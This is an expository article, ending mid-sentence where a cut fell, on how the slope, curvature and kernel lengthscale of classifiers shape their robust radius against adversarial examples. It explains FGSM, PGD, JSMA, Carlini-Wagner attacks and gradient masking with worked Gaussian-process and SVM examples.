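# How the smoothness of a classifier's decision function affects its vulnerability to adversarial examples

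## Classifiers, evasion attacks and the meaning of smoothness

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, an email or a file, to one of a fixed set of classes. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Spam filters, malware detectors and image recognition networks are open to such attacks, and the change to an image can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

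Which attacks succeed depends partly on how steeply a classifier's decision function changes with the input, and on how quickly that steepness itself changes. Researchers often call both properties "smoothness". In Gaussian process classifiers and some support vector machines, the designer can set smoothness by hand before training. In deep neural networks, it results from training, so researchers have to measure it or train for it. The evidence on whether smoother classifiers are safer is hard to interpret, partly because "smoothness" covers several properties and partly because attacks differ in how they use the function's shape.

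### The decision function and its boundary

Most classifiers compute a number and then use it to choose a class. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) attacks malware detectors that compute a continuous score for each file and label the file legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. This score is the value of the decision function, written f. A network with more than two classes computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

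The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. With two classes, this is where f is zero. For more than two classes, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) takes two at a time and uses the difference of their logits as f, so the boundary between them is where that difference is zero. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface in that space, usually of 783 dimensions.

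### Evasion as an optimisation problem

The attacker wants a small change δ that has a large effect. There are two common ways to write this down. One asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x)

The minimum is the robust radius of the classifier at x. Carlini and Wagner use a stricter version in which the attacker chooses the wrong class t in advance. They also require x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

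The other form fixes a budget ε and asks for the most damage within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct class and L is the loss, which training tries to minimize. Biggio and colleagues use this form with the score in place of the loss. They assume an attacker who wants the file misclassified as confidently as possible, because a defender could catch an input just past the boundary by moving the threshold a little. Real applications add other constraints. For PDF files, their attacker may only increase the feature counts, because new objects are easy to insert but old ones are hard to remove without corrupting the file.

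Both forms need a measure of size. Three norms dominate the literature, and for an image with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1 they work as follows:

- L0 counts the pixels that change. Turning three black pixels white gives an L0 distance of 3.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. Changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives an L2 distance of 1.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1.

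The norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 produces an L∞ distance of only 0.1, but an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L0 distance of 784. A robust radius is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated, and a classifier that does well in one norm may do poorly in another. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

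### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at best submit inputs and observe the outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, distinguish five levels of attacker knowledge, from an attacker who has both the network and its training data to one who has only collected some pairs of inputs and outputs.

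An attacker who doesn't know the target model's details can use a transferred attack. They train or borrow a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the target. Biggio and colleagues build the surrogate by sending samples to the target and using its outputs as training labels. Transfer works often enough that Carlini and Wagner consider the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative.

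Transferred attacks are still a weaker test than white-box attacks, so using them alone can easily overstate a classifier's robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to resist attack and then measured their accuracy under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 89% under the strongest white-box attacks and over 95% under black-box and transferred ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 46% under the strongest white-box attacks and 64% under black-box and transferred ones.

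### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), replaces the loss around x with a linear approximation. Within an L∞ budget of ε, the change that most increases this approximate loss moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel.

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

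FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step of fixed size. It works because small changes to many pixels add up. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, the step moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ distance stays at ε. For logistic regression, where the score is linear, FGSM finds the worst possible change within L∞ distance ε. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. Where the function curves, the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss a distance ε away.

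**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** The remedy is to take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the budget. FGSM is the single-step case with α = ε. Because the loss has many local maxima, Mądry and colleagues run the attack repeatedly from random points inside the budget. They ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the maxima were far apart. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, but concede that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient-based attacks would not find.

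**The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).** Papernot and colleagues set out to change few pixels, which makes theirs an L0 attack. The attacker computes the derivative of every class output F with respect to every pixel. For a target class t, let aᵢ be the derivative of Fₜ with respect to pixel i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The saliency of the pixel is

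Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and otherwise 0

A high saliency value marks a pixel that raises the target class's score and lowers the others. The attacker changes the best pixel by a fixed amount, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class or the limit on changes is reached. In practice, few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack picks pairs in which one pixel can compensate where the other falls short. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the target class 97.10% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. JSMA takes many steps, but each is greedy and large. It uses local derivatives to select pixels, then changes them by as much as their full range.

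**Carlini and Wagner's attack.** This one goes after the smallest change directly. The condition that the class must be t is awkward for an optimiser, so Carlini and Wagner turn it into a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Z are the logits. With κ = 0, the penalty falls to zero once the target class's logit equals the largest of the other logits, and a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification. The attack keeps pixels in range by writing x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising over w. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds. In the paper's comparison of penalties, this took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, while FGSM takes a single step. The attack also restarts from random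 points near the original image, and it has variants for L0 and L∞. An optimised attack is one of this type, which searches over many steps, often for the smallest change that works.

Carlini and Wagner deliberately used logits in the penalty. When they built it from the softmax probabilities instead, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited both ends of the path. The target's logit was nearly linear along such paths. The same network, with the same predicted classes, could therefore look extremely flat or nearly linear depending on whether one differentiated its probabilities or its logits.

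### Slope, function curvature and boundary curvature

Three quantities need separate names.

Slope is the size of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, or the corresponding quantity for the loss. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. Its output is 0.11 at the point (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), an average slope of 14 between the two points.

Function curvature is how fast the gradient of f changes as the input changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the input, measures it. A linear function has no curvature, however steep it is.

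Boundary curvature is how strongly the decision boundary itself bends as a surface in the input space. Paiton and colleagues derive it from the other two. For a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary, it is, up to a sign convention,

κ(v) = vᵀ∇²f(x)v / ‖∇f(x)‖

If the boundary is a sphere of radius r, this gives 1/r in every direction.

Multiplying f by ten makes its gradient and Hessian ten times larger, so slope and function curvature also grow tenfold. The inputs where f is zero stay the same, so the boundary and every robust radius are unchanged. κ is also unchanged, because the two factors of ten in its formula cancel. The table gives these quantities for five decision functions of two inputs. The robust radius is for the point (1, 0) in the L2 norm, and the other columns are evaluated at the boundary point nearest to it.

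| Decision function | Slope | Largest function curvature | Boundary curvature | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| exp(x₁) − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ‖x‖ − 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ‖x‖² − 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10(‖x‖² − 4) | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first two functions share a straight boundary, and the last three share a circular one. The slope varies by a factor of 40, but the nearest adversarial example is always at distance 1. A curved function can have a straight boundary, as exp(x₁) − 1 does.

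The literature uses "smooth" and related terms loosely. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021) describe curvature as "flat" or "steep", although steepness refers to slope. The quantity they set is the lengthscale, the distance over which the model's kernel treats two inputs as similar. It affects both slope and curvature but is distinct from them. Biggio and colleagues allow for functions "not smooth enough for a gradient descent to work well", which is about how useful gradients are to an attacker. In mathematics, a non-smooth function is one that lacks derivatives. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are non-smooth in this sense. They consist of linear pieces, so the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists, and Paiton and colleagues had to train networks with a smoother unit before they could apply their formula.

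Papers that define curvature with an equation may still define it differently. Paiton and colleagues collected the formulas used in earlier work on decision boundaries. A 2018 formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues omits the division by the gradient norm, so its value changes when f is rescaled. Another formula, from 2019, uses the Hessian of the loss and so measures function curvature.

From here on, slope, function curvature and boundary curvature have only the meanings above. I call models that differ in lengthscale long-lengthscale and short-lengthscale classifiers, even where the original papers use other names. "Smoothness" is only a loose name for the whole subject.

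### Where the nearest example lies, and whether an attack finds it

All the evidence on smoothness raises the questions of how far away the nearest adversarial example is and whether a given attack finds it. The distance depends on the classifier, the input and the norm, and whether the attack succeeds in finding the example also depends on the attack itself. Mądry and colleagues describe the aim of defence as a model that has no adversarial examples, or at least none that an attacker can easily find, but these are very different achievements.

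The robust radius can be no larger than the change used in a successful attack, but a failed attack doesn't bound it. As Carlini and Wagner point out, attacks give upper bounds on robustness, a lower bound requires a proof, and the upper bound is of little use if the attack is weak.

Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then found adversarial examples for every image tested on the distilled networks. The earlier attacks had missed examples that already existed, a pattern now known as gradient masking.

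## What the lengthscale does to a decision function

The lengthscale is a parameter of the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian or squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The similarity between two inputs is 1 when they are identical, 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ, and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Whether a given ℓ is long depends on the data. Two 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to 28 apart in L2 distance, so a lengthscale of 4 may be short for images but very long for points one or two units apart.

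The formula above is the standard one, as in Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. Software for support vector machines usually uses γ = 1/(2ℓ²), so a large γ means a short lengthscale. The formula printed by Grosse and colleagues has the lengthscale in the numerator, so a small value would produce a wide kernel. In their text, however, a small lengthscale produces a narrow kernel, as in the standard form.

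The lengthscale ℓ changes how quickly a decision function varies, but not its smoothness in the strict mathematical sense, because the RBF kernel has derivatives of every order whatever its lengthscale. According to Rasmussen and Williams, random one-dimensional functions with this kernel as their covariance cross zero going upwards 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of distance on average. That is once every 25 units for ℓ = 4 and once every 1.6 units for ℓ = 0.25.

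### Two classifiers built from kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel multiplied by a variance σ_f² gives their covariances. The function therefore tends to have similar values at inputs that are close together relative to the lengthscale ℓ.

To classify with a Gaussian process, Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, put this distribution on a hidden function f and passed f through the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which gives the probability of the first class. Class labels make the exact distribution of f after training intractable. They used Laplace's approximation, which finds the most probable values of f at the training points and fits a Gaussian around them. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary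 Gaussian Process Classification*, compared several Gaussian approximations of this kind. In all of them, the mean of f is a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each training point:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The predicted probability also averages over the remaining uncertainty about f. Because the sigmoid is symmetric, this probability still equals 0.5 exactly where the mean of f is zero, so the mean can serve as the decision function.

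A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. With an RBF kernel, its decision function has nearly the same form:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

The labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, and C sets the penalty for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The SVM gives nonzero weight only to points that are on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas every training point contributes to a Gaussian process classifier. Far from the data, all kernel values approach zero, so the Gaussian process score approaches zero and the SVM score approaches the offset b.

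Both models limit the size of the weights, and these limits matter as much as the lengthscale. The limit is C in the SVM. It is σ_f² in a Gaussian process classifier with the sigmoid above and Laplace's approximation, because each weight's magnitude is σ_f² times a probability.

### The slope and curvature of one kernel

Let u = x − x′ and let r be its length. Differentiating the kernel once and then twice with respect to x gives

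∇k = −(u/ℓ²) · k

∇²k = (1/ℓ²) · (uuᵀ/ℓ² − I) · k

The magnitude of the kernel's slope at distance r from its centre is therefore (r/ℓ²) · exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). It is zero at the centre, where the kernel peaks. Its derivative with respect to r contains the factor 1 − r²/ℓ², so the slope is greatest at r = ℓ, where it equals e^(−1/2)/ℓ, or about 0.61/ℓ. At r = 5ℓ it has fallen to about 0.00002/ℓ.

The second derivative is −k/ℓ² in any direction perpendicular to u. Along u it is (r²/ℓ² − 1) · k/ℓ², which is negative for r < ℓ, zero at r = ℓ and positive beyond. The curvature is greatest in magnitude at the centre, where it is 1/ℓ² and the slope is zero. Halving the lengthscale therefore doubles the greatest slope and quadruples the greatest curvature.

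This holds for one kernel with a weight of one. The slope of a whole decision function is at most 0.61/ℓ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the weights also change with ℓ.

### Two training points

The smallest useful example has one input dimension and two training points, at +1 and −1, with labels +1 and −1. Suppose f must equal the label at each point. By symmetry the two weights are w and −w. The kernel between the points is exp(−2/ℓ²), so f(1) = w(1 − exp(−2/ℓ²)) = 1, and

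f(x) = [exp(−(x−1)²/(2ℓ²)) − exp(−(x+1)²/(2ℓ²))] / (1 − exp(−2/ℓ²))

This function is the mean of a Gaussian process fitted to the labels without noise. It is also the decision function of an SVM whose C is large enough not to constrain the solution. A Gaussian process classifier with Laplace's approximation produces the same function multiplied by a constant.

| Lengthscale ℓ | Weight w | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 1 | Slope at x = 2 |
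|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.5 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 0.31 | −0.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.011 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | −0.005 |

The slopes differ enormously, but the boundary doesn't move. Rearranging the formula makes this plain:

f(x) = exp((1 − x²)/(2ℓ²)) · sinh(x/ℓ²) / sinh(1/ℓ²)

The exponential is always positive and sinh has the sign of its argument, so f is positive to the right of zero and negative to the left for every ℓ. The robust radius of the point at 1 is therefore always 1.

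As ℓ grows, the exponential tends to 1 and the ratio of sinh terms tends to x, so f approaches a straight line. At ℓ = 4 it is already close to that line, with scores of 0.51 at x = 0.5 and 1.82 at x = 2, compared with 0.5 and 2 on the line. The score keeps rising until about x = 4, three units past the training point, then falls towards zero. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect in three dimensions. With two clusters of training points inside a unit cube and a lengthscale of 2, the highest and lowest scores lay outside the cube.

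At ℓ = 1 the function is steepest at the boundary and peaks at x = 1.2, a little beyond the training point. At x = 2 the slope is negative, so increasing x now lowers the score.

At ℓ = 0.25 the function is the steepest of the three, although the table could suggest that it is flat everywhere. Its slope is about 2.4 at x = 0.75 and x = 1.25, one lengthscale either side of the training point, but the steep parts are narrow. The score falls from 1 at the training point to 0.14 half a unit away and 0.0003 at x = 2. The gradient is almost exactly zero at the training point itself, which makes gradient-based attacks that start there difficult.

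The slope at ℓ = 4 is as high as 1 because of the weights. A single kernel with that lengthscale is never steeper than 0.15, but training multiplies it by 8.5 so that the decision function reaches the labels. Setting C = 1 limits the SVM's weights to 1, and its slope at the boundary is then only 0.12 (taking b = 0, as the symmetry allows). For a Gaussian process classifier with σ_f = 1, the slope there falls from 0.50 at ℓ = 1 to 0.06 at ℓ = 4. So a long lengthscale may make a classifier slightly flatter or much flatter, depending on how large its weights can get.

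### What changes with real data

The boundary stayed fixed because the training data were symmetric, and adding one more point can make it move with ℓ. If we add a point at 3 with label +1 and again require f to equal every label, the boundary near zero is at 0.00 for ℓ = 0.25, 0.04 for ℓ = 1 and −0.17 for ℓ = 4. As ℓ increases, the robust radius of the point at −1 rises from 1.00 to 1.04 and then falls to 0.83, while that of the point at 1 falls from 1.00 to 0.96 and then rises to 1.17, so neither has a steady trend. At ℓ = 4 there is also a second boundary at 4.4, beyond all the training data.

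The second boundary comes from the way RBF interpolation behaves at very long lengthscales. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the variance grows as the kernel widens, the fitted function tends to a polynomial, even though the kernel itself becomes flat. This polynomial is a straight line through two points and a parabola through three. The parabola here crosses zero at −0.24 and 4.24, so a long lengthscale doesn't always make the function almost linear. With less variance, the function tends to a polynomial of lower degree, and with none it shrinks to zero.

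A longer lengthscale also makes the weights harder to compute accurately. In the three-point example at ℓ = 4, the weights are about −21, 33 and −15, large numbers that nearly cancel. *Worst-case optimal approximation with increasingly flat Gaussian kernels* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which the equations for the weights become increasingly ill-conditioned as the kernel flattens, while the function the weights define usually stays well behaved.

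In *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, Keerthi and Lin analyzed SVMs at both extremes of the lengthscale ℓ, for data in which one class is clearly larger than the other. As ℓ goes to infinity with C fixed, the SVM underfits completely and assigns every input to the larger class. If C instead grows in proportion to ℓ², the SVM converges to a linear SVM.

At the other extreme, with a very short lengthscale and a large enough C, the SVM classifies every training point correctly but assigns the smaller class only a small island around each of its points and the larger class everything else. If C is too small, the islands disappear. scikit-learn's documentation page *RBF SVM parameters* warns that no choice of C will prevent overfitting when γ is too large. This is true but incomplete, because a small C replaces the overfitting with a classifier that ignores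 one class.

Keerthi and Lin illustrate their results with 11 points in one class and 7 in the other, and their formulas give the size of the islands. In the limit of short lengthscales, b is 4/18, or 0.22, and each point in the smaller class has a weight of 22/18, or 1.22. The score around such a point is 0.22 − 1.22 · exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), which reaches zero at r ≈ 1.85ℓ. The robust radius of these seven points therefore shrinks in proportion to the lengthscale. A new input from the smaller class that falls outside the islands is misclassified even without an attack. A new input from the larger class is usually classified correctly, and an attacker has to find one of the small islands to change that.

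A Gaussian process classifier has no offset, so away from its training points the score is close to zero and the predicted probability is close to 0.5. The class then depends on a tiny difference between kernels. Gradients there are just as small, and following them may not lead to the other class. In the notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, which fixes the lengthscale at 0.4, some attacks move away from the data altogether.

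A designer can lengthen or shorten the lengthscale only so far before accuracy on ordinary inputs suffers. Nickisch and Rasmussen write that the lengthscale "has to be suited to the data". Smith and colleagues trained Gaussian process classifiers to tell MNIST zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images summarised by four representative points. Accuracy was 90.5% at a lengthscale of 2.2, 100% at 10 and at 21.5, and 99% at 46.4. On an easy task like this one, lengthscales that differ by a factor of more than four give almost the same accuracy, so a designer can choose among them for security.

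## How slope and curvature affect the nearest adversarial example and the search for it

A few gradient computations are enough to measure the slope and curvature at an input. The robust radius is harder to find because it depends on the decision boundary, which may be some distance away. If the loss near the input is almost quadratic, slope and curvature together bound the radius. They also determine how far from the input an attack can rely on the gradient computed there.

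### Limits on the robust radius

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive these limits for two classes and the L2 norm. They approximate the loss around x by a quadratic function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The classifier gets an input wrong once the loss reaches a threshold. For the logarithmic loss, the threshold is log 2, or about 0.69, where the correct class has a probability of 0.5. Let c be the gap between the loss at x and the threshold, g the slope ‖∇L(x)‖, and H the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. The largest eigenvalue of H, ν, is the greatest upward curvature in any direction, and the derivation assumes it is not negative.

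A change of size d raises the loss by at most gd through the linear term, and it does so when it points along the gradient. The quadratic term adds at most ½νd², when the change points along u, the eigenvector that belongs to ν. An adversarial example needs a total rise of c, so its size must satisfy gd + ½νd² ≥ c. Solving for d gives a lower bound on the robust radius r:

r ≥ (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

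For an upper bound, one change that works is enough. Let a be the size of the gradient's component along u. A step of size d along u, in whichever direction the loss slopes upwards, raises the loss by ad + ½νd². The upper bound is therefore the same formula with a in place of g:

r ≤ (a/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/a²) − 1)

The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to u. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average a/g of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. For two random directions in the CIFAR-10 input space, the ratio would be about 0.02. The table gives the bounds for c = g = 1 and a = 0.5.

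| Curvature ν | Lower bound on r | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The loss and slope at x are the same in every row. Two classifiers can therefore have the same confidence and slope at an input but very different distances to their nearest adversarial examples.

As curvature grows, both bounds approach √(2c/ν), which doesn't depend on the slope, so flattening a highly curved classifier at x barely increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With c = 1 and ν = 100, reducing the slope from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound only from 0.13 to 0.14, but it leaves an attacker at x with no gradient to follow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

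Lower curvature enlarges the radius if c and g stay the same, but training rarely changes one of the three quantities alone. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could set. Accuracy under attack was highest when that value was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. They attribute the fall at low values to networks too limited to fit the data, and the fall at high values to the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is a different quantity from ν. They trained each setting only once, so the exact range is uncertain.

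### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The bounds hold for the quadratic function, and they apply to the classifier only if the two agree all the way to the boundary. For example, suppose a one-dimensional classifier has the decision function f(x) = kx and the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵏˣ), and the input is x = 1. The boundary is at zero, so the robust radius is 1 for every k. The formula gives 1.03 when k = 1, but 17.4 when k = 10.

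The second classifier is so confident at x = 1 that its loss there is almost zero and almost flat. The loss rises steeply only near the boundary, and its slope and curvature at x don't show this. The lower bound is guaranteed only if ν is a limit on the curvature at every point within that distance, not just at x.

Since the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients at points a finite distance h apart:

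Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

This detects changes of slope between the linear pieces that a Hessian at a single point misses. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is still a common measure of curvature. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) compares it across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and treats smaller values as a sign of robustness. That inference is safe only when the models being compared have similar c and g.

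### Three ways in which a gradient step fails

A one-step attack approximates f(x + δ) by f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ. By Taylor's theorem, the error of this approximation is half the squared length of the step times the curvature in the step's direction, taken at some point along the step. An FGSM step that moves each of 784 pixels by 0.25 has an L2 length of 7, so the error is 24.5 times the curvature, and even slight curvature can make it larger than the change that the gradient predicts.

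*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the error of the linear approximation to the loss of CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The error was around 0.1 for networks trained on attacks of four or more steps and around 10 for networks trained on attacks of one or two steps. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the approximation useless.

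An attack on the classifier with two training points can treat f as a straight line and step from x to x − f(x)/f′(x), where that line would reach zero. The table shows where this step leads from the training point at x = 1, and the distance that the quadratic formula predicts when the loss is −f.

| Lengthscale ℓ | Linear step lands at | Distance by linear estimate | Distance by quadratic estimate | True distance |
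|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | −2.2 | 3.2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.35 | 1 |

At ℓ = 4 the function is nearly straight, and the step lands just past the boundary. At ℓ = 1 the step overshoots because the function is much flatter at the training point than at the boundary, so extrapolating from the gradient at the training point overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of three. The attack still succeeds, since the input at −2.2 has a score of −0.56 and belongs to the other class, but the change is more than three times as large as necessary. Where the other class occupies only a small isolated region, a step this long could pass over it.

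At ℓ = 0.25 the gradient at the training point is almost zero, and the step ends so far away that both kernels, and hence the score, are zero. The quadratic estimate of the distance is too short, because the function bends down sharply at the training point and then levels out.

FGSM is less sensitive to tiny gradients because it uses only their sign. At ℓ = 0.25, an FGSM step of 1.1 still crosses the boundary, but FGSM fails once the computer rounds the gradient to zero. At ℓ = 0.1, the kernel centred on the opposite training point has a value of about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in single precision, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the input doesn't move. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) also found zero gradients in two deep networks trained on voting data and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The networks often assigned one class a probability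 of exactly 1.

Finally, the gradient can point away from the boundary. At x = 2 with ℓ = 1, the score is 0.69 and the slope is negative, so gradient descent increases x to lower the score. The linear step lands at 3.04, where the score is 0.14, and every later step goes further in the same direction. The score approaches zero but never crosses it, however large the budget. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) demonstrates the same failure in support vector machines with narrow kernels.

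Curvature can make a gradient-based attack fail even where the gradient is large. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. One-step attacks failed against it even though its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for a standard network. The loss curved sharply very close to each image, and one-step and multi-step attacks moved the image in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.02 between them, compared with 0.13 for the standard network. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moved the attack out of the curved region and made it much stronger within the same limit on total perturbation size.

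Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show how much these errors can distort a comparison. The researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 network within an L∞ budget of 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The fine-tuning greatly reduced the network's curvature.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under 7 PGD steps | Under 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
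| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, almost every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but FGSM, which takes only one step, missed more than a third of them. On the fine-tuned network, FGSM did nearly as well as a twenty-step attack. Reducing the curvature thus made adversarial examples rarer and the remaining ones easier to find. Testing only with FGSM would show a gap of 23 percentage points between the networks, when the real gap was at least 56.

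### What optimisation adds

Smaller steps reduce overshooting. The error of each linear prediction grows with the square of the step size, so dividing a step into ten and recomputing the gradient before each smaller step reduces the accumulated error by a factor of about ten. Starting from x = 1, steps of 0.1 that follow the sign of the gradient cross the boundary on the eleventh step for all three lengthscales in the table.

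They don't help at x = 2 with ℓ = 1, where every step leads further from the boundary, so the attacker needs random restarts. The score peaks at x = 1.2, and descent from any point between the peak and the boundary leads to the other class. With a budget of 2.5, the attacker can start anywhere between −0.5 and 4.5, and 34% of this range lies left of the peak. A single random start therefore works about a third of the time, and ten starts all fail only 1.6% of the time. With hundreds of dimensions, the useful starting points may be a far smaller share of the total.

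A better objective can remove the problem altogether. In the two-point example, the score is positive exactly when the kernel centred at 1 is larger than the kernel centred at −1. An attacker can therefore replace the score with the difference of their logarithms:

log k(x, 1) − log k(x, −1) = 2x/ℓ²

This is a straight line through zero. For any lengthscale, one linear step from any input lands exactly on the boundary. The classifier and its robust radii are unchanged, so the earlier difficulty came entirely from the function the attacker chose to differentiate. Carlini and Wagner's use of logits instead of probabilities relies on the same idea, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified loss to overcome zero gradients.

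The last step is to search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. After the overshoot to −2.2, an attacker can halve the interval between that point and the original input, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about 0.003. In many dimensions, this search finds only the crossing along one line, and the boundary may be closer in another direction. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore adjusts both the direction and the size of the change.

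An attack that finds the smallest change ends at the decision boundary, where the classifier barely favors the wrong class. If the wrong class's score were clearly higher, the attacker could shrink the change slightly and, because the function is continuous, still have an adversarial example. The smallest change therefore leaves the scores of the two classes tied, and practical attacks stop just past that point. Rounding the pixel values or slightly moving the boundary can return such examples to their original class.

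NIST (2025), the US standards agency, contrasts this objective with that of Biggio and colleagues, who looked for the most confident misclassification. A more confident misclassification requires moving farther past the boundary, and the extra distance depends on the function's shape there. In the two-point example, an attacker starting at x = 1 must move 1.49 at ℓ = 4 and 1.71 at ℓ = 0.25 to reach a score of −0.5, although the boundary is at distance 1 in both cases.

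### Gradient masking and its signs

In gradient masking, a classifier appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design causes this effect. The paper distinguishes three kinds: gradients that are missing or wrong, often because part of the classifier has no derivative; gradients that vary with randomness inside the classifier; and gradients that vanish or explode in a very deep computation.

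They list five signs that an attack is failing for such a reason:

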